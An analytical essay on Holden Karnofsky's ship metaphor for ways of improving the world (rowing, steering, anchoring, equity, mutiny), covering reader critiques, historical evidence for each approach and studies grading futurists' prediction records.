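# Karnofsky's Ship Metaphor: Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity and Mutiny

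## The ship and the five ways to help the people on it

Holden Karnofsky compares the world to a ship and describes five ways to improve life for everyone aboard in *Rowing, steering, anchoring, equity, mutiny*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, on 9 November 2021. Rowing means helping the ship go faster, steering means changing its heading, anchoring means holding it where it is, equity means making relations among the passengers fairer, and mutiny means challenging whoever is in command.

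Karnofsky was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he had co-founded, now called Coefficient Giving. It split its leadership in two in 2021, as Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*. Alexander Berger took charge of global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes. Karnofsky kept the grants aimed at the very long-run future, including those on pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. He left in April 2024 and later joined the AI company Anthropic, according to the listing for the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*.

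Longtermism is the view behind Karnofsky's half of the grants. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define it roughly as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority. People who call for long-term thinking usually mean decades or perhaps a century, but longtermists take seriously the idea that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that we can predictably affect how their lives go.

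Transformative AI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it by its impact, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) focuses on AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

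In *Has Life Gotten Better?* Karnofsky had asked what a chart of average quality of life since the dawn of humanity would look like. His rough answer was that life improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution and that the trend over the much longer period before it is unclear. He interrupted his series about history with the ship post to explain why the shape of such a chart matters. A tech founder who wants faster drug development and an activist who wants to end capitalism can both sincerely say they are working for a better world, yet each may think the other is a fool or a fraud. Karnofsky thinks many of these rifts come from disagreement about where the world is heading by default. The founder is helping if more wealth and technology lead somewhere good, but is making things worse, even with kind motives, if they lead somewhere bad. Karnofsky offers this as a different angle from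 the usual argument over how much governments should intervene.

The Cold Takes post defines the five approaches as follows.

| Approach | On the ship | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing | Reach the current destination sooner | Advance science, technology and economic growth, so that people can do more of whatever they want to do |
| Steering | Head for a better destination | Anticipate future states of the world (climate change, transformative AI, utopia, dystopia) and act on them early |
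| Anchoring | Keep the ship where it is | Prevent change in general, or return the world to how it was a generation or two ago |
| Equity | Make relations between the people aboard fairer | Redistribute resources; campaign for disadvantaged groups |
| Mutiny | Challenge the ship's purpose and its power structure | Radically change the systems that govern power and resources, such as capitalism |

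### Rowing

Rowers believe that lives will improve as people gain wealth, knowledge and technical ability, without anyone needing a specific plan for improving them. Karnofsky finds this attitude among investors and entrepreneurs such as Marc Andreessen and Patrick Collison, and among libertarian-leaning economists such as Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. He also finds it at funders of open-ended science like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and in much of the global development world, including the World Bank. As the World Bank example suggests, rowing shouldn't be equated with free markets. Many people credit governments with some of the biggest contributions to growth, through public education or research agencies like DARPA, which funds research for the US military.

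Karnofsky takes the case against rowing seriously. Many of rowing's keenest advocates have spent their lives getting rich, and they believe the way to help the world is to go on creating wealth, which suits them. He doesn't accuse them of lying, because people drift towards worldviews that justify the choices they have already made. Their theory is also incomplete, since wealth and technology reduce disease and hunger but also damage the environment and create new risks of global catastrophe. Even the time a washing machine saves may go into competing with the neighbours for status.

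Karnofsky thinks there is a good case for rowing, based on the record of the last couple of centuries. He says someone reasoning from scratch in the year 0 could not have told whether more wealth and technology would be good for people, and he puts the best case for rowing as "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." He expects it to keep working for at least the next few decades. He makes an exception for a dramatic acceleration in progress, which he would approach with caution.

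### Steering

Steering focuses on a particular future event or condition, often decades away. Its supporters think some of these are important and foreseeable enough to justify acting well in advance. Karnofsky's most mainstream example is work on climate change, which aims to avoid one specific bad outcome. He regards steering as the least common of the five ideas of doing good, and says people are generally sceptical of any plan that reaches more than about twenty years ahead.

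Longtermists are Karnofsky's main example of committed steerers. They look for specific events that could change the direction of the long-run future, above all the arrival of advanced AI, which might amount to a new species more powerful than humans. Many also favour differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies and delaying others so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. Karnofsky finds this thinking rare among other people, who tend to be for or against science as a whole.

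Karnofsky calls himself "very bullish" on the longtermist kind of steering and also supports work on climate change. This is surprising, because he thinks steering has an unimpressive record, with historical Communism as an embarrassing case. His main reason is that the decisive events of the future are easier to foresee now than they used to be. His suspicion of the rowers may apply to him too, since he was running a grants programme for steering when he wrote this. He adds that longtermists could do more to face the limits on how well anyone can steer.

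### Anchoring

Anchorers want to keep things as they are or return to how they were fairly recently. Karnofsky associates this attitude with conservatives, especially social conservatives, though he sees it in other people too. He names no individual or institution as an example. Of the five views, this one gets the least argument: he briefly mentions trust in the established practices of earlier generations but says little else about why a thoughtful person might hold it.

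Karnofsky is usually "not excited about anchoring", though he says it depends on which practices someone wants to preserve. The world has changed extraordinarily fast for more than two hundred years, and he expects this to continue for decades whatever anyone does, so people who want stability mostly can't have it. He also doubts that the last generation or two deserve imitation, and thinks people tend to exaggerate how good the past was. He does like one version of anchoring, making changes gradually so that a society can correct its course as it goes. But he thinks modern developed countries nearly always do this already, so he sees little need for more of it in most areas.

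### Equity

Equity is the most familiar approach. Its supporters want to make the world fairer now, without waiting for growth to reach everyone or betting on a particular future event. Karnofsky includes redistribution from rich to poor, through charity or politics, and advocacy for women, people of colour and people born in low-income countries. He also includes efforts to improve services for people who would otherwise go without, such as the global health research that the Gates Foundation funds.

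Karnofsky thinks most people credit equity work with good intentions, so they argue mainly about its results. Critics say some of it backfires, as when a higher minimum wage puts low-paid people out of work. Others say it slows growth, which would have helped everyone more in the end. His example of this view is *Dead Aid*, a book against foreign aid that he says he picked for its vividness, not its quality. Karnofsky is usually positive about equity. He rates its record as very good and finds it hard to imagine much of the world's progress without both equity and rowing.

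### Mutiny

Mutineers hold roughly the opposite premises to rowers. They think the system is broken, or that the wrong people and institutions run it, so extra wealth and technology are likely to make things worse or at least no better. They therefore think it is most useful to change how people exercise power and allocate resources. Karnofsky hears this most often in attacks on philanthropy and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The critics see a paradox in using money made under capitalism to repair the damage capitalism does. He cites the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, the writer Anand Giridharadas, the philanthropist Peter Buffett and the Guerrilla Foundation, which funds activists.

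Mutiny is the category Karnofsky is least satisfied that he understands. Some people who talk about changing the system want revolutionary change, such as abolishing private property. Some want much more redistribution, which he would classify as equity. Others express solidarity and anger without proposing any distinctive policy. It can be hard to tell which of these someone means. Peter Buffett, for example, called for a new operating system "built from the ground up" but also wrote that he was not calling for an end to capitalism.

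Karnofsky reserves "mutiny" for the revolutionary programme, and he is sceptical of it. He has heard few specific proposals apart from socialist and Marxist ones, which he rejects. He broadly agrees with Rob Wiblin, an effective altruist, that sudden dramatic changes usually turn out worse than gradual ones. He also thinks there has been astonishing progress under the existing order, since nearly all humans were poor until recently. He is nonetheless sympathetic to dramatically more redistribution, which he classes as equity rather than mutiny.

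### Choosing a job

These verdicts do not follow from the metaphor itself. Suppose a ship full of refugees is two weeks from a harbour that will take them in. Drinking water is running low, the charts are good, the sea ahead is empty, and the passengers chose the captain. Rowing comes first on this ship. Sharing the water fairly matters too, but a long debate about better harbours or a fight over the helm would cost lives.

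Now suppose the captain of an identical ship has secretly sold the passengers to a mine owner at the next port. Rowing brings them closer to the mine. Fair rations would make the voyage more bearable but wouldn't change where it ends. Mutiny is the priority here, and a passenger too frightened to join in could still help by rowing badly.

A passenger could row on the refugee ship and rebel on the mine owner's ship without any change in values, because the right job depends on where the ship is going and who decided that. It also depends on what lies ahead. If the refugee ship were heading for a reef, someone would need to steer away from it before anyone rowed harder.

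Samuel Knoche made a similar point on 1 December 2021, in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post. Another commenter, Larks, had suggested that slowing down is often prudent when there is danger ahead. Knoche replied that if the people at the helm are heading blindly for the icebergs, mutiny might be worth considering, and if people on the lower decks are drowning, the ship should race for land. Knoche didn't think the metaphor was very informative until people had made sense of the world they actually live in.

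Karnofsky would probably agree, since he likes the analogy partly because it leaves the answer "totally unclear". He wants it to direct people to factual questions, such as what happens by default as humanity gains more technology, wealth and power over its environment, who can change that, and how efforts to do so have gone so far. People can't observe the answers directly, so he relies on each approach's track record. He admits that people will interpret the same history very differently.

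### Where the political camps fit

Karnofsky also uses three of the categories to sort familiar political positions, according to whether each camp looks kindly on rowing, equity and mutiny.

| Rowing | Equity | Mutiny | Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Against | For | Extreme Marxists |
| Against | For | For | The radical left |
| Against | For | Against | The less radical left that is still sceptical of markets and growth |
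| Against | Against | Against | Many conservatives ("anchoring") |
| For | Against | Against | Libertarians and economic conservatives |
| For | For | Against | "Neoliberals", the "pro-market left" |

Three yes-or-no attitudes give eight combinations, but the table has six. Karnofsky drops the two that favour both rowing and mutiny because he considers such views obscure. He sometimes meets people with similar views, who think that a broken culture has slowed progress and that only a radical overhaul of institutions will get it going again.

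In Karnofsky's table, anchoring has a row but no column because he thinks it is mostly incompatible with the other approaches. Someone who wants the ship to stay where it is has little reason to row it or seize it, so a column for anchoring would add almost nothing. The anchoring row describes people who reject all the other approaches.

He leaves steering out for a different reason. He considers it mostly independent of the usual political divisions and usually absent from political debate. A libertarian and a radical leftist could both want to prepare for transformative AI, or both ignore it, without changing their minds about markets, redistribution or revolution.

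## Where the categories overlap and what they leave out

In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky mentions public education under rowing and education reform under equity. He also splits medical research, putting the Howard Hughes Medical Institute under rowing and the Gates Foundation's global health research under equity.

Karnofsky comes closest to giving a rule for sorting work into categories when he discusses equity. He concedes that a more equal world might also grow faster and prepare better for particular events, so equity work can help with rowing and steering. But he says that work "whose proximate goal is equity" tends to look different from work that aims directly at the other two. A project's proximate goal is its immediate aim, whatever else its supporters hope will follow.

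### Sorting work by its immediate goal

The rule works well for medical research. Karnofsky notes that the big science funders often lead with the goal of fighting disease, which makes them sound like the Gates Foundation. But they tend to fund basic science with very open-ended goals. A grant to study how cells repair themselves could help almost anyone, in ways nobody can list in advance, while a grant for a malaria vaccine is meant for people who would otherwise go without one. Both might eventually save the lives of poor children, but the two funders would choose different applicants.

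Schools are a harder case because the immediate goal visibly affects what gets funded. Suppose an education ministry can afford either a new engineering university or extra reading lessons for children who have fallen behind. A ministry that mainly wants growth might choose the university, while one that mainly wants fairness would choose the reading lessons.

Now suppose the ministry opens primary schools in villages that have none. One official supports this because literate workers produce more, and another because village children deserve the same start as city children. Both would build the same schools and hire the same teachers. We would learn little about the schools by calling the project half rowing and half equity, or by finding out which official had the final say.

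This isn't a serious problem for Karnofsky, who mainly wants to explain why people disagree. If the ministry's budget shrank and it had to close some of the schools, the two officials might well choose different ones. Knowing that one of them had been rowing from the start would help explain the disagreement.

### Is equity a kind of steering?

Karnofsky also collected readers' responses in a forum thread, *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces* (Karnofsky, 2021). In October 2025, the commenter joshcmorrison wrote there that he didn't understand why equity wasn't a form of steering. If the ship's path leads to unequal outcomes and some passengers want a more redistributive direction, they seem to be asking for a change of course.

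He is right if steering just means heading for a better destination, since a fairer society is a better destination for anyone who values fairness. Karnofsky's real-world description of steering is narrower because it requires anticipation. A food bank doesn't need to anticipate much, because it feeds people who are hungry this week and would be just as useful if nobody could predict the next thirty years.

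Even the narrower description leaves some overlap. Someone might expect automation to put most of the world's wealth in the hands of a few companies by 2050, and campaign now for the public to own a share of them. That person is steering toward equality. I don't think any definition could remove this overlap completely, because steering is a way of working and equity is one of the goals it can serve.

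Karnofsky had already suggested a clearer boundary in the same thread. In November 2021 Matt Ball asked him where to put organisations that only try to reduce pain, such as One Step for Animals and Open Philanthropy's own programme for farm animals. Karnofsky replied in January 2022 that he thought of them as equity, but admitted his wording hadn't made this clear. He defined equity more broadly as improving the daily lives of those on the ship, whatever its course and whoever decides it.

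This keeps the food bank out of steering and can include animals if they count as passengers. But it drops fairness, since better meals for every passenger, rich or poor, would now count as equity. It also doesn't fit all of Karnofsky's examples. He counts civil rights movements as successes of equity, but many of them fought for the vote, which concerns who decides.

### What counts as mutiny

The border between equity and mutiny is just as unclear. *Reflecting on steering pitfalls and history*, a forum post responding to Karnofsky, objects that his account of equity doesn't distinguish systemic visions from specific ones. A campaign for wheelchair ramps and a plan for a classless society both seek fairer relations between people, but the second would require far more power to carry out.

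Karnofsky distinguishes overthrowing the system from large redistribution and from an attitude of solidarity. His example of the redistributive sense is *How to Be an Antiracist*, which calls capitalism and racism "conjoined twins" but defines capitalism as opposition to fairly modest goals, such as redistributing wealth and preventing monopolies. The book also praises Elizabeth Warren, a US senator who has described herself as "capitalist to the bone".

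To illustrate solidarity, Karnofsky quotes a socialist who had interviewed fellow socialists around the United States. The interviewees were united by discomfort and anger that a few people own so much while many work hard for very little, but they had no very clear shared vision of how a socialist economy would work.

Karnofsky reserves "mutiny" for overthrowing the system because that meaning best fits the complaint about philanthropists who make their money under capitalism. Running a hedge fund clearly conflicts with a plan to abolish private property, but he finds it unclear how it would undermine redistribution or solidarity. He is sympathetic to both, so the narrow definition also lets him reject mutiny while agreeing with many of the people who use its language.

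In the comments on the forum's copy of the Cold Takes post, David Manheim agreed that overthrow was the correct reading. But he saw it as an often dangerous rhetorical strategy for taking power, separate from a vision of what to build afterwards.

Other readers suggested visions that Karnofsky had missed. Daniel Filan offered some from the right, including anarcho-capitalism, which would abolish the state and leave even law and policing to private firms. He also suggested futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's idea for a system in which voters choose the goals and prediction markets are used to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. Peter Gebauer added several from the left, including participatory economics and the self-governing region of Rojava in northern Syria.

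Filan's examples fit the definition of mutiny easily, since they would replace the way a society makes decisions. They also make it harder to treat mutiny as the opposite of rowing. An anarcho-capitalist may want to abolish the state because they think it gets in the way of growth.

In January 2023, Ian Turner asked how Karnofsky would classify populist movements such as Donald Trump's presidency and Brexit. Turner thought they were a kind of mutiny, because their supporters were driven more by a sense that the system wasn't working for them than by a specific idea of what should replace it. By Karnofsky's definitions, though, a grievance with no plan for change is closer to an attitude than to a mutiny.

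Brexit's supporters had one specific demand, to move decisions from Brussels back to London. That changed who was in charge without abolishing private property or anything like it. It also returned Britain to an arrangement it had given up in 1973, the kind of return anchorers want. So Brexit looks like a mutiny carried out by anchorers, a combination missing from Karnofsky's table of political camps.

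### Reform without revolution

Riikka Ajantaival objected that Karnofsky moves between a broad and a narrow idea of mutiny. Karnofsky introduces it as rethinking "the way the world operates and the way decisions are made", which could include a new voting system or a better-run parliament, but his criticisms are aimed at revolution. Ajantaival shared Karnofsky's doubts about revolution but wanted effective altruists to invest heavily in finding better ways to reform institutions, with as little harm as possible during the transition.

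Ajantaival mainly argues that this would improve steering. Someone who cares about the ship's course can push it in the best direction they can think of today. They can also try to make sure that future steerers are capable, have accurate information and want what is best for everyone. If the ship will pass several major crossroads, as Ajantaival expects, the second job may matter more, because a good turn at one won't help much at the next if the incentives aboard keep pulling the ship off course.

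The same reasoning applies to equity. A government can redistribute income every year or find and change the rules that keep producing inequality.

Karnofsky probably wouldn't disagree. He quotes Rob Wiblin's wish to "tinker with government or economic systems to make them work better", but this tinkering doesn't fit naturally into any of the five categories. It isn't revolutionary enough for Karnofsky's mutiny, and it needn't involve any particular future event. Under his constructive version of anchoring, change should be gradual, but that concerns the speed of a reform and not its subject.

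### Maintenance, and Klein's five questions

The journalist Ezra Klein liked the scheme and wanted more steering in public debate, but he thought Karnofsky had missed an obvious category, which he called maintenance. A boat needs maintenance when it is heading in a reasonable direction but breaking down, or when its crew is too badly organised to make decisions or even row effectively. Klein put people who work on democracy in this category, along with those who work on state capacity (a government's ability to do what it sets out to do). His comments, from 30 November 2021, appear with Karnofsky's response in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*.

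Maintenance can require major changes, which distinguishes it from anchoring, although both involve looking after what already exists. A tax office, for example, may have to replace forty-year-old software and retrain its staff in order to go on collecting taxes. The proximate-goal rule helps distinguish maintenance from rowing, which it resembles because a sound ship goes faster. The tax office's immediate goal is to work properly, and it would need to do so whether the government spent the money on laboratories, pensions or flood defences.

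Klein's other criticism was that Karnofsky treats the five approaches as separate and even competing. He thought people rarely favour just one, and preferred to turn the categories into questions that everyone should answer, whatever their worldview. Where are you trying to steer? Does rowing or mutiny get you closer? What maintenance do you need, what does equity look like along the way, and what should you try to anchor?

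An environmentalist might want to steer toward a rich world with no net carbon emissions by 2050. She thinks rowing will get her closer than mutiny, because solar panels and batteries become cheaper as companies make more of them. Her plan needs many new power lines, so the maintenance she cares about most is fixing the planning offices that take ten years to approve one. To her, equity means supporting coal miners who lose their jobs and keeping electricity affordable for poor households. She wants to anchor the laws that protect forests and wetlands.

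Suppose she meets someone who believes that only the end of capitalism will bring emissions down. They want to reach the same destination, and they probably agree about the miners and the wetlands too. They disagree about whether rowing or mutiny will get them there, which is a narrower dispute than the labels "rower" and "mutineer" suggest. Klein's questions also reveal a conflict within her own plan, because the best route for a power line may run through a wetland.

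Karnofsky replied that he basically agreed with all of it and that "maintenance" was a good addition. He pointed out that he had never presented the categories as mutually exclusive, and that his table of political camps combines them. That's fair, but Klein also asks how the parts of a worldview fit together, and his version includes a role for steering.

### Steering a movement

Joshua Teperowski Monrad, who worked on biological risks at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, applied the metaphor to effective altruism. He thought the movement was paying too much attention to rowing and too little to steering.

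Monrad changed the meaning of both words. He used "rowing" to mean increasing the movement's power through new recruits, more money and allies in government. Karnofsky's rowers want people in general to be more able to do whatever they want, whereas Monrad's rowers want one group to have more influence. In Karnofsky's metaphor, Monrad's rowers might be more like passengers trying to get closer to the helm.

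Monrad's idea of steering includes choosing better aims and asking whether the crew, its methods and its equipment are good enough. He wanted future members to be able to steer better than the present ones. Research into which global problems matter most would count as steering, and so would checking that research for blind spots.

Monrad gave three reasons for doing more steering. A movement can gain power without having good aims, so steering is easy to neglect. Bad habits and a narrow membership become harder to change as a movement grows. And he knew a handful of people who had left the movement after hundreds of hours of work because they had lost faith in its direction.

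One of Monrad's proposals was to pay for good criticism. In March 2022, *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* referred readers to his post on the subject, and he was one of the contest's organisers. Red teaming means deliberately looking for the weaknesses in a plan. *Announcing a contest EA criticism and red teaming* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) offered $100,000 in prizes and opened the contest to people with no connection to effective altruism.

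Monrad's steering overlaps with Klein's maintenance and Ajantaival's reforms. If a government set up an independent office to check its forecasts and publish the mistakes, Klein could call this maintenance, because it helps the crew make decisions. Monrad could call it steering, and Ajantaival could call it a reform of the system that makes better steering possible. They differ mainly in emphasis. Klein worries about a crew that can't function, Ajantaival about the incentives the crew faces, and Monrad about whether the crew can notice its own mistakes.

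Linch Zhang, a researcher who commented on Monrad's post, saw a danger in putting so much under steering. The word has pleasant associations, especially among effective altruists, who already think of themselves as steerers. In practice, a call to steer may be hard to distinguish from anchoring, equity or mutiny. For example, a proposal to stop and reconsider longtermism could be an attempt to find a better course or to hold the movement still. Monrad accepted that he might have brought in some controversial views under a less controversial heading. Klein's separate word helps here because people can agree that a crew needs better instruments while disagreeing about where to go.

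## What history shows about each approach

Karnofsky wants people to choose among the five approaches partly by looking at how each has done so far. That works only if they credit past improvements to the right approach and have reason to think it will keep working. Credit is hard to assign because the categories overlap. If a village school counts as both rowing and equity, for example, the literacy it produces can be credited to both. An approach that worked in the past may also fail when conditions change, just as a crew that has done well by rowing across open sea has learned little about what to do near rocks.

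### Rowing

The case for rowing is that life has improved for most people over about two hundred years, for reasons Karnofsky admits he doesn't understand. To check the trend, he went through the charts on Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics. Extreme poverty has fallen worldwide since 1820, child mortality has fallen since 1800, and literacy has risen over the same period. But suicide rates are mostly unchanged since 1950, and deaths from drug use have risen since 1990. He found no good long-run data on whether people enjoy their jobs or find their lives meaningful.

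Child mortality gives the best sense of how large the improvement is. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky averaged figures for modern foraging societies, which researchers use as a rough guide to life before farming. About 20% of children in these societies died before age one and about 35% before age fifteen. In today's rich countries, fewer than 1% die before fifteen. Harms such as pollution and status anxiety would have to be very large to outweigh this improvement.

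But two centuries is a short time. Karnofsky found that only 6 of the 73 figures in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues life has improved start before 1700. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, he guesses that the rise of farming from about 10,000 BCE made the average life worse. More people lived under rigid hierarchies or in slavery, and violent deaths may have roughly doubled. Child mortality looks flat from about 400 BCE until the industrial era.

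Incomes seem to have risen at some point between the start of farming and the year 0, by which time people had larger buildings and better tools. Karnofsky thinks it quite plausible that people became richer and more powerful without becoming better off. This suggests that wealth doesn't automatically improve lives. Something about the last two centuries made it do so, and anyone who expects rowing to keep improving lives is assuming that this condition will last.

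Karnofsky holds these views tentatively. Some archaeological studies put life expectancy before farming at about 20 years, while studies of modern foragers suggest about 35. If the lower figure is right, health may have been improving slowly for most of history, and the evidence in favor of rowing would cover a much longer period.

### Whose lives count?

These figures cover only humans. Karnofsky had written in the same series that factory farming was a "massive negative development" and that a chart of average animal welfare would probably look very different. Ben West quoted this in the comments on the forum's copy of the Cold Takes post. He argued that if the trend includes every creature that can feel, it is negative or at least unclear, so extending it into the future isn't very exciting. He called this a "knockdown counterargument". West thought there were compelling reasons to expect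 a good future, but that the trend wasn't one of them.

Karnofsky replied in January 2022 that it was a good point but that he was still sympathetic to rowing. He expected factory farming to follow the path of air pollution, which got worse as countries industrialised and then better as they became richer. He thought wealthier consumers would have better substitutes for meat, including meat grown from cells. He conceded that this was no longer "pure trend extrapolation".

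That is a large concession, because a case that had rested on results alone now depended on a theory about why one bad trend would reverse. The comparison with air pollution is also weaker than it looks, because the people who paid for cleaner air would breathe it, whereas chickens can't vote or buy anything. Another commenter, Charles He, pointed out that effective altruists and Open Philanthropy were already leading the effort to improve farm animals' lives. That work aims directly at animal welfare rather than growth, so even if factory farming declines, rowing may deserve only part of the credit.

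Linch Zhang agreed with West about the trend but offered another defence of rowing. As wealth and technology grow, people with power get more say over the world, and the number of people with power has historically been rising, so more individuals can get what they want. Zhang wrote that anyone who argues this is bad has to appeal to a further problem, such as people not knowing what they want or being unable to cooperate. It takes good evidence to show that such a problem outweighs the direct benefit.

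This improves on "it seems to be going well" because it explains both the trend and West's exception. Humans gained power and their lives improved, while farm animals gained none. But it makes the case for rowing depend on who will hold power next, and problems of cooperation are common. If every boat in a fishing fleet gets a better engine, each captain can do more of what he wants, but the fleet may catch all the fish within a few years.

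### Equity

Karnofsky rates equity's record highly because of civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid, though he doesn't try to measure what each contributed. The charts he collected are consistent with this view. For example, girls' schooling has been catching up with boys' since 1870, and homosexuality has become legal in more countries.

Growth may explain part of the change in schooling, since richer families can more easily keep their daughters in class. Growth alone seems less likely to explain the repeal of laws against homosexuality, since people had to campaign for it. This is a good reason to think equity work has mattered, but it isn't enough to decide whether a donor's next million dollars should go to a campaign or a laboratory.

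### Revolutions

David Manheim, commenting on the Cold Takes post, was even more sceptical of sudden change than Karnofsky. He compared radical reform without revolution to rebuilding a bicycle into a motorcycle without stopping. Revolutionaries, he wrote, smash the bicycle first and hope to make a motorcycle from diagrams, and he rated their chances "somewhere between never-before-done and impossible".

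Samuel Knoche suggested that the leaders of the American Revolution had created what is now arguably the most successful country in the world, more or less from scratch. Several people replied that those leaders had kept most of what already existed. Charles He thought nearly every domestic institution had existed before the revolution, and Larks noted that American lawyers still argue over an English statute of 1328. Larks thought the revolution was rather like a mutiny after which the ship kept largely the same course.

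Knoche thought this understated the change from a monarchy to the first modern liberal constitutional republic. Matthew Barnett added that the American example had directly inspired the French Revolution, which is not usually considered conservative. Manheim accepted the case as weak evidence against his view, or at least evidence that smaller revolutions fail less often than bigger ones.

Knoche's other main example was Japan's Meiji Restoration. After the United States forced Japan to open to the outside world in 1853, reformers overthrew the shogun and restored the emperor, and in less than a century a nearly medieval society became an industrial one. Knoche saw this as a mixture of mutiny, steering and rowing. He also mentioned the revolutions that ended Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, although those countries needed them only because of an earlier mutiny by the Bolsheviks.

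These cases are evidence against the idea that rapid political change always fails. They are much weaker evidence against Karnofsky, who reserves "mutiny" for programmes like abolishing private property, which neither the American revolutionaries nor the Meiji reformers attempted. A list of successes also doesn't show how often such attempts fail, and Knoche himself thought mutinies go wrong more often than not.

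Zhang brought in better evidence by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, a 2009 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. French armies conquered large parts of Europe during and after the Revolution. In many places they abolished the traditional legal system, introduced the Napoleonic Code and weakened the local elites. Europe had so many small states that the economists could compare territories the French had reformed with similar ones nearby that they had not.

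The reformed territories' towns and economies grew faster, especially after 1850, and the economists found no evidence that the invasions had harmed growth. They suggest that the French broke the power of oligarchies that had resisted change, which left these places readier for industry. Some of the old elites returned after 1815 but couldn't restore the old order. The economists also think other imposed reforms often fail because they aren't radical enough.

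The economists found no support for one argument for anchoring, often made by people who trust established practices, that institutions which developed slowly suit a place better than anything a planner could design.

The study's support for mutiny is less clear. Manheim replied that the French were importing systems after about ten years of checking that they worked, so the study didn't test novel ones. The success of a tried legal code is weak evidence for an untested plan, such as an economy without private property. The French were also a foreign army, which makes this more like another ship's crew coming aboard than a mutiny. And faster growth after 1850 didn't compensate peasants who lost sons to the wars in 1805.

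### Acting early

Karnofsky counts historical Communism as a failure of steering because it explicitly aimed at a long-term utopia. But Communists also overthrew governments and abolished private property, so by his own definitions they were mutineers as well. Their failures may be better evidence about mutiny than about steering. A city that builds a higher sea wall because it expects the sea to rise is also steering, but it has very little in common with the Communists.

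The shortage of successes is harder to explain away. Karnofsky couldn't point to clear examples of people who anticipated a particular development more than ten or twenty years ahead and successfully acted on it. Researchers at AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy had looked for such cases, but he thought longtermists hadn't found much. A footnote to the Cold Takes post lists three possible examples that people had suggested to him: early action to protect the ozone layer, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and perhaps America's approach to the Cold War.

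The ozone case shows how hard it is to decide what counts as steering. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy ozone, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. That looks like steering, because much of the feared harm still lay decades ahead. But scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so the agreement could equally be called a reaction to damage that governments could already see.

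### Can anyone see that far ahead?

Steering is hopeless if nobody can predict events decades away. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised this worry about Karnofsky's views on AI, asking how well past thinkers had done, including those who weren't famous for being right. In 2022 Karnofsky paid the consultancy Arb Research to find out. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he vaguely remembered the phrase and looked it up. He hoped to avoid picking people for their accuracy, and these three were famous for entertaining stories.

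Arb searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, for predictions about technology and its effects. It left out their fiction. Graders marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). Many predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of that author's dated ones. Karnofsky then kept those that looked at least thirty years ahead.

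| Author | Correct, of those marked right or wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct among difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 14 | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 48 | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 7 | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke did about as well overall, but many of his hits amounted to saying progress would be fairly slow. Heinlein's correct predictions included the impossibility of time travel. Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre as a group but far from clueless, and he thought that was good enough to justify taking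 AI forecasts seriously.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year after grading predictions by people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu marked 4 of 59 predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as correct, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 8 out of 79, or 10%, on one chapter of *Futurewise*.

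Some of the gap comes from who was on each list. Wikipedia's futurists became known for predicting enormous changes, and Luu found that they tended to apply exponential trends to subjects they barely understood. Luu also looked at people who knew their field well, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions right, although most of those covered only the next five to ten years. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory and admitted that this could introduce bias. Karnofsky's choice may also be biased, since a science fiction writer whose imagined future soon looked silly was probably less likely to be included in a "Big Three".

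How predictions are graded matters just as much. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, even though Sputnik launched eight years later, because Heinlein was describing a Moon where elderly people could retire. Luu thought the grading was too generous. Arb gave full marks to a statement that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent, which Luu would have refused to grade because it only extended an existing trend.

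Luu also objected that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which should count as wrong. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in the same column, so we can't separate the two. If every prediction in that column counted as wrong, Asimov would fall from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Those scores are still well above Kurzweil's 7%, so leaving out near misses explains only part of the difference.

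Kurzweil's predictions are a useful check because several people have graded them. Volunteers scored 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky cites the result that 52% were flatly false, but Luu noticed that this was a share of all the votes cast, and volunteers had chosen which predictions to grade. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction instead, 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32, or about 30%, came out as "false". Averaging moves predictions that people disagree about towards the middle of the scale, so fewer come out as clearly true or clearly false.

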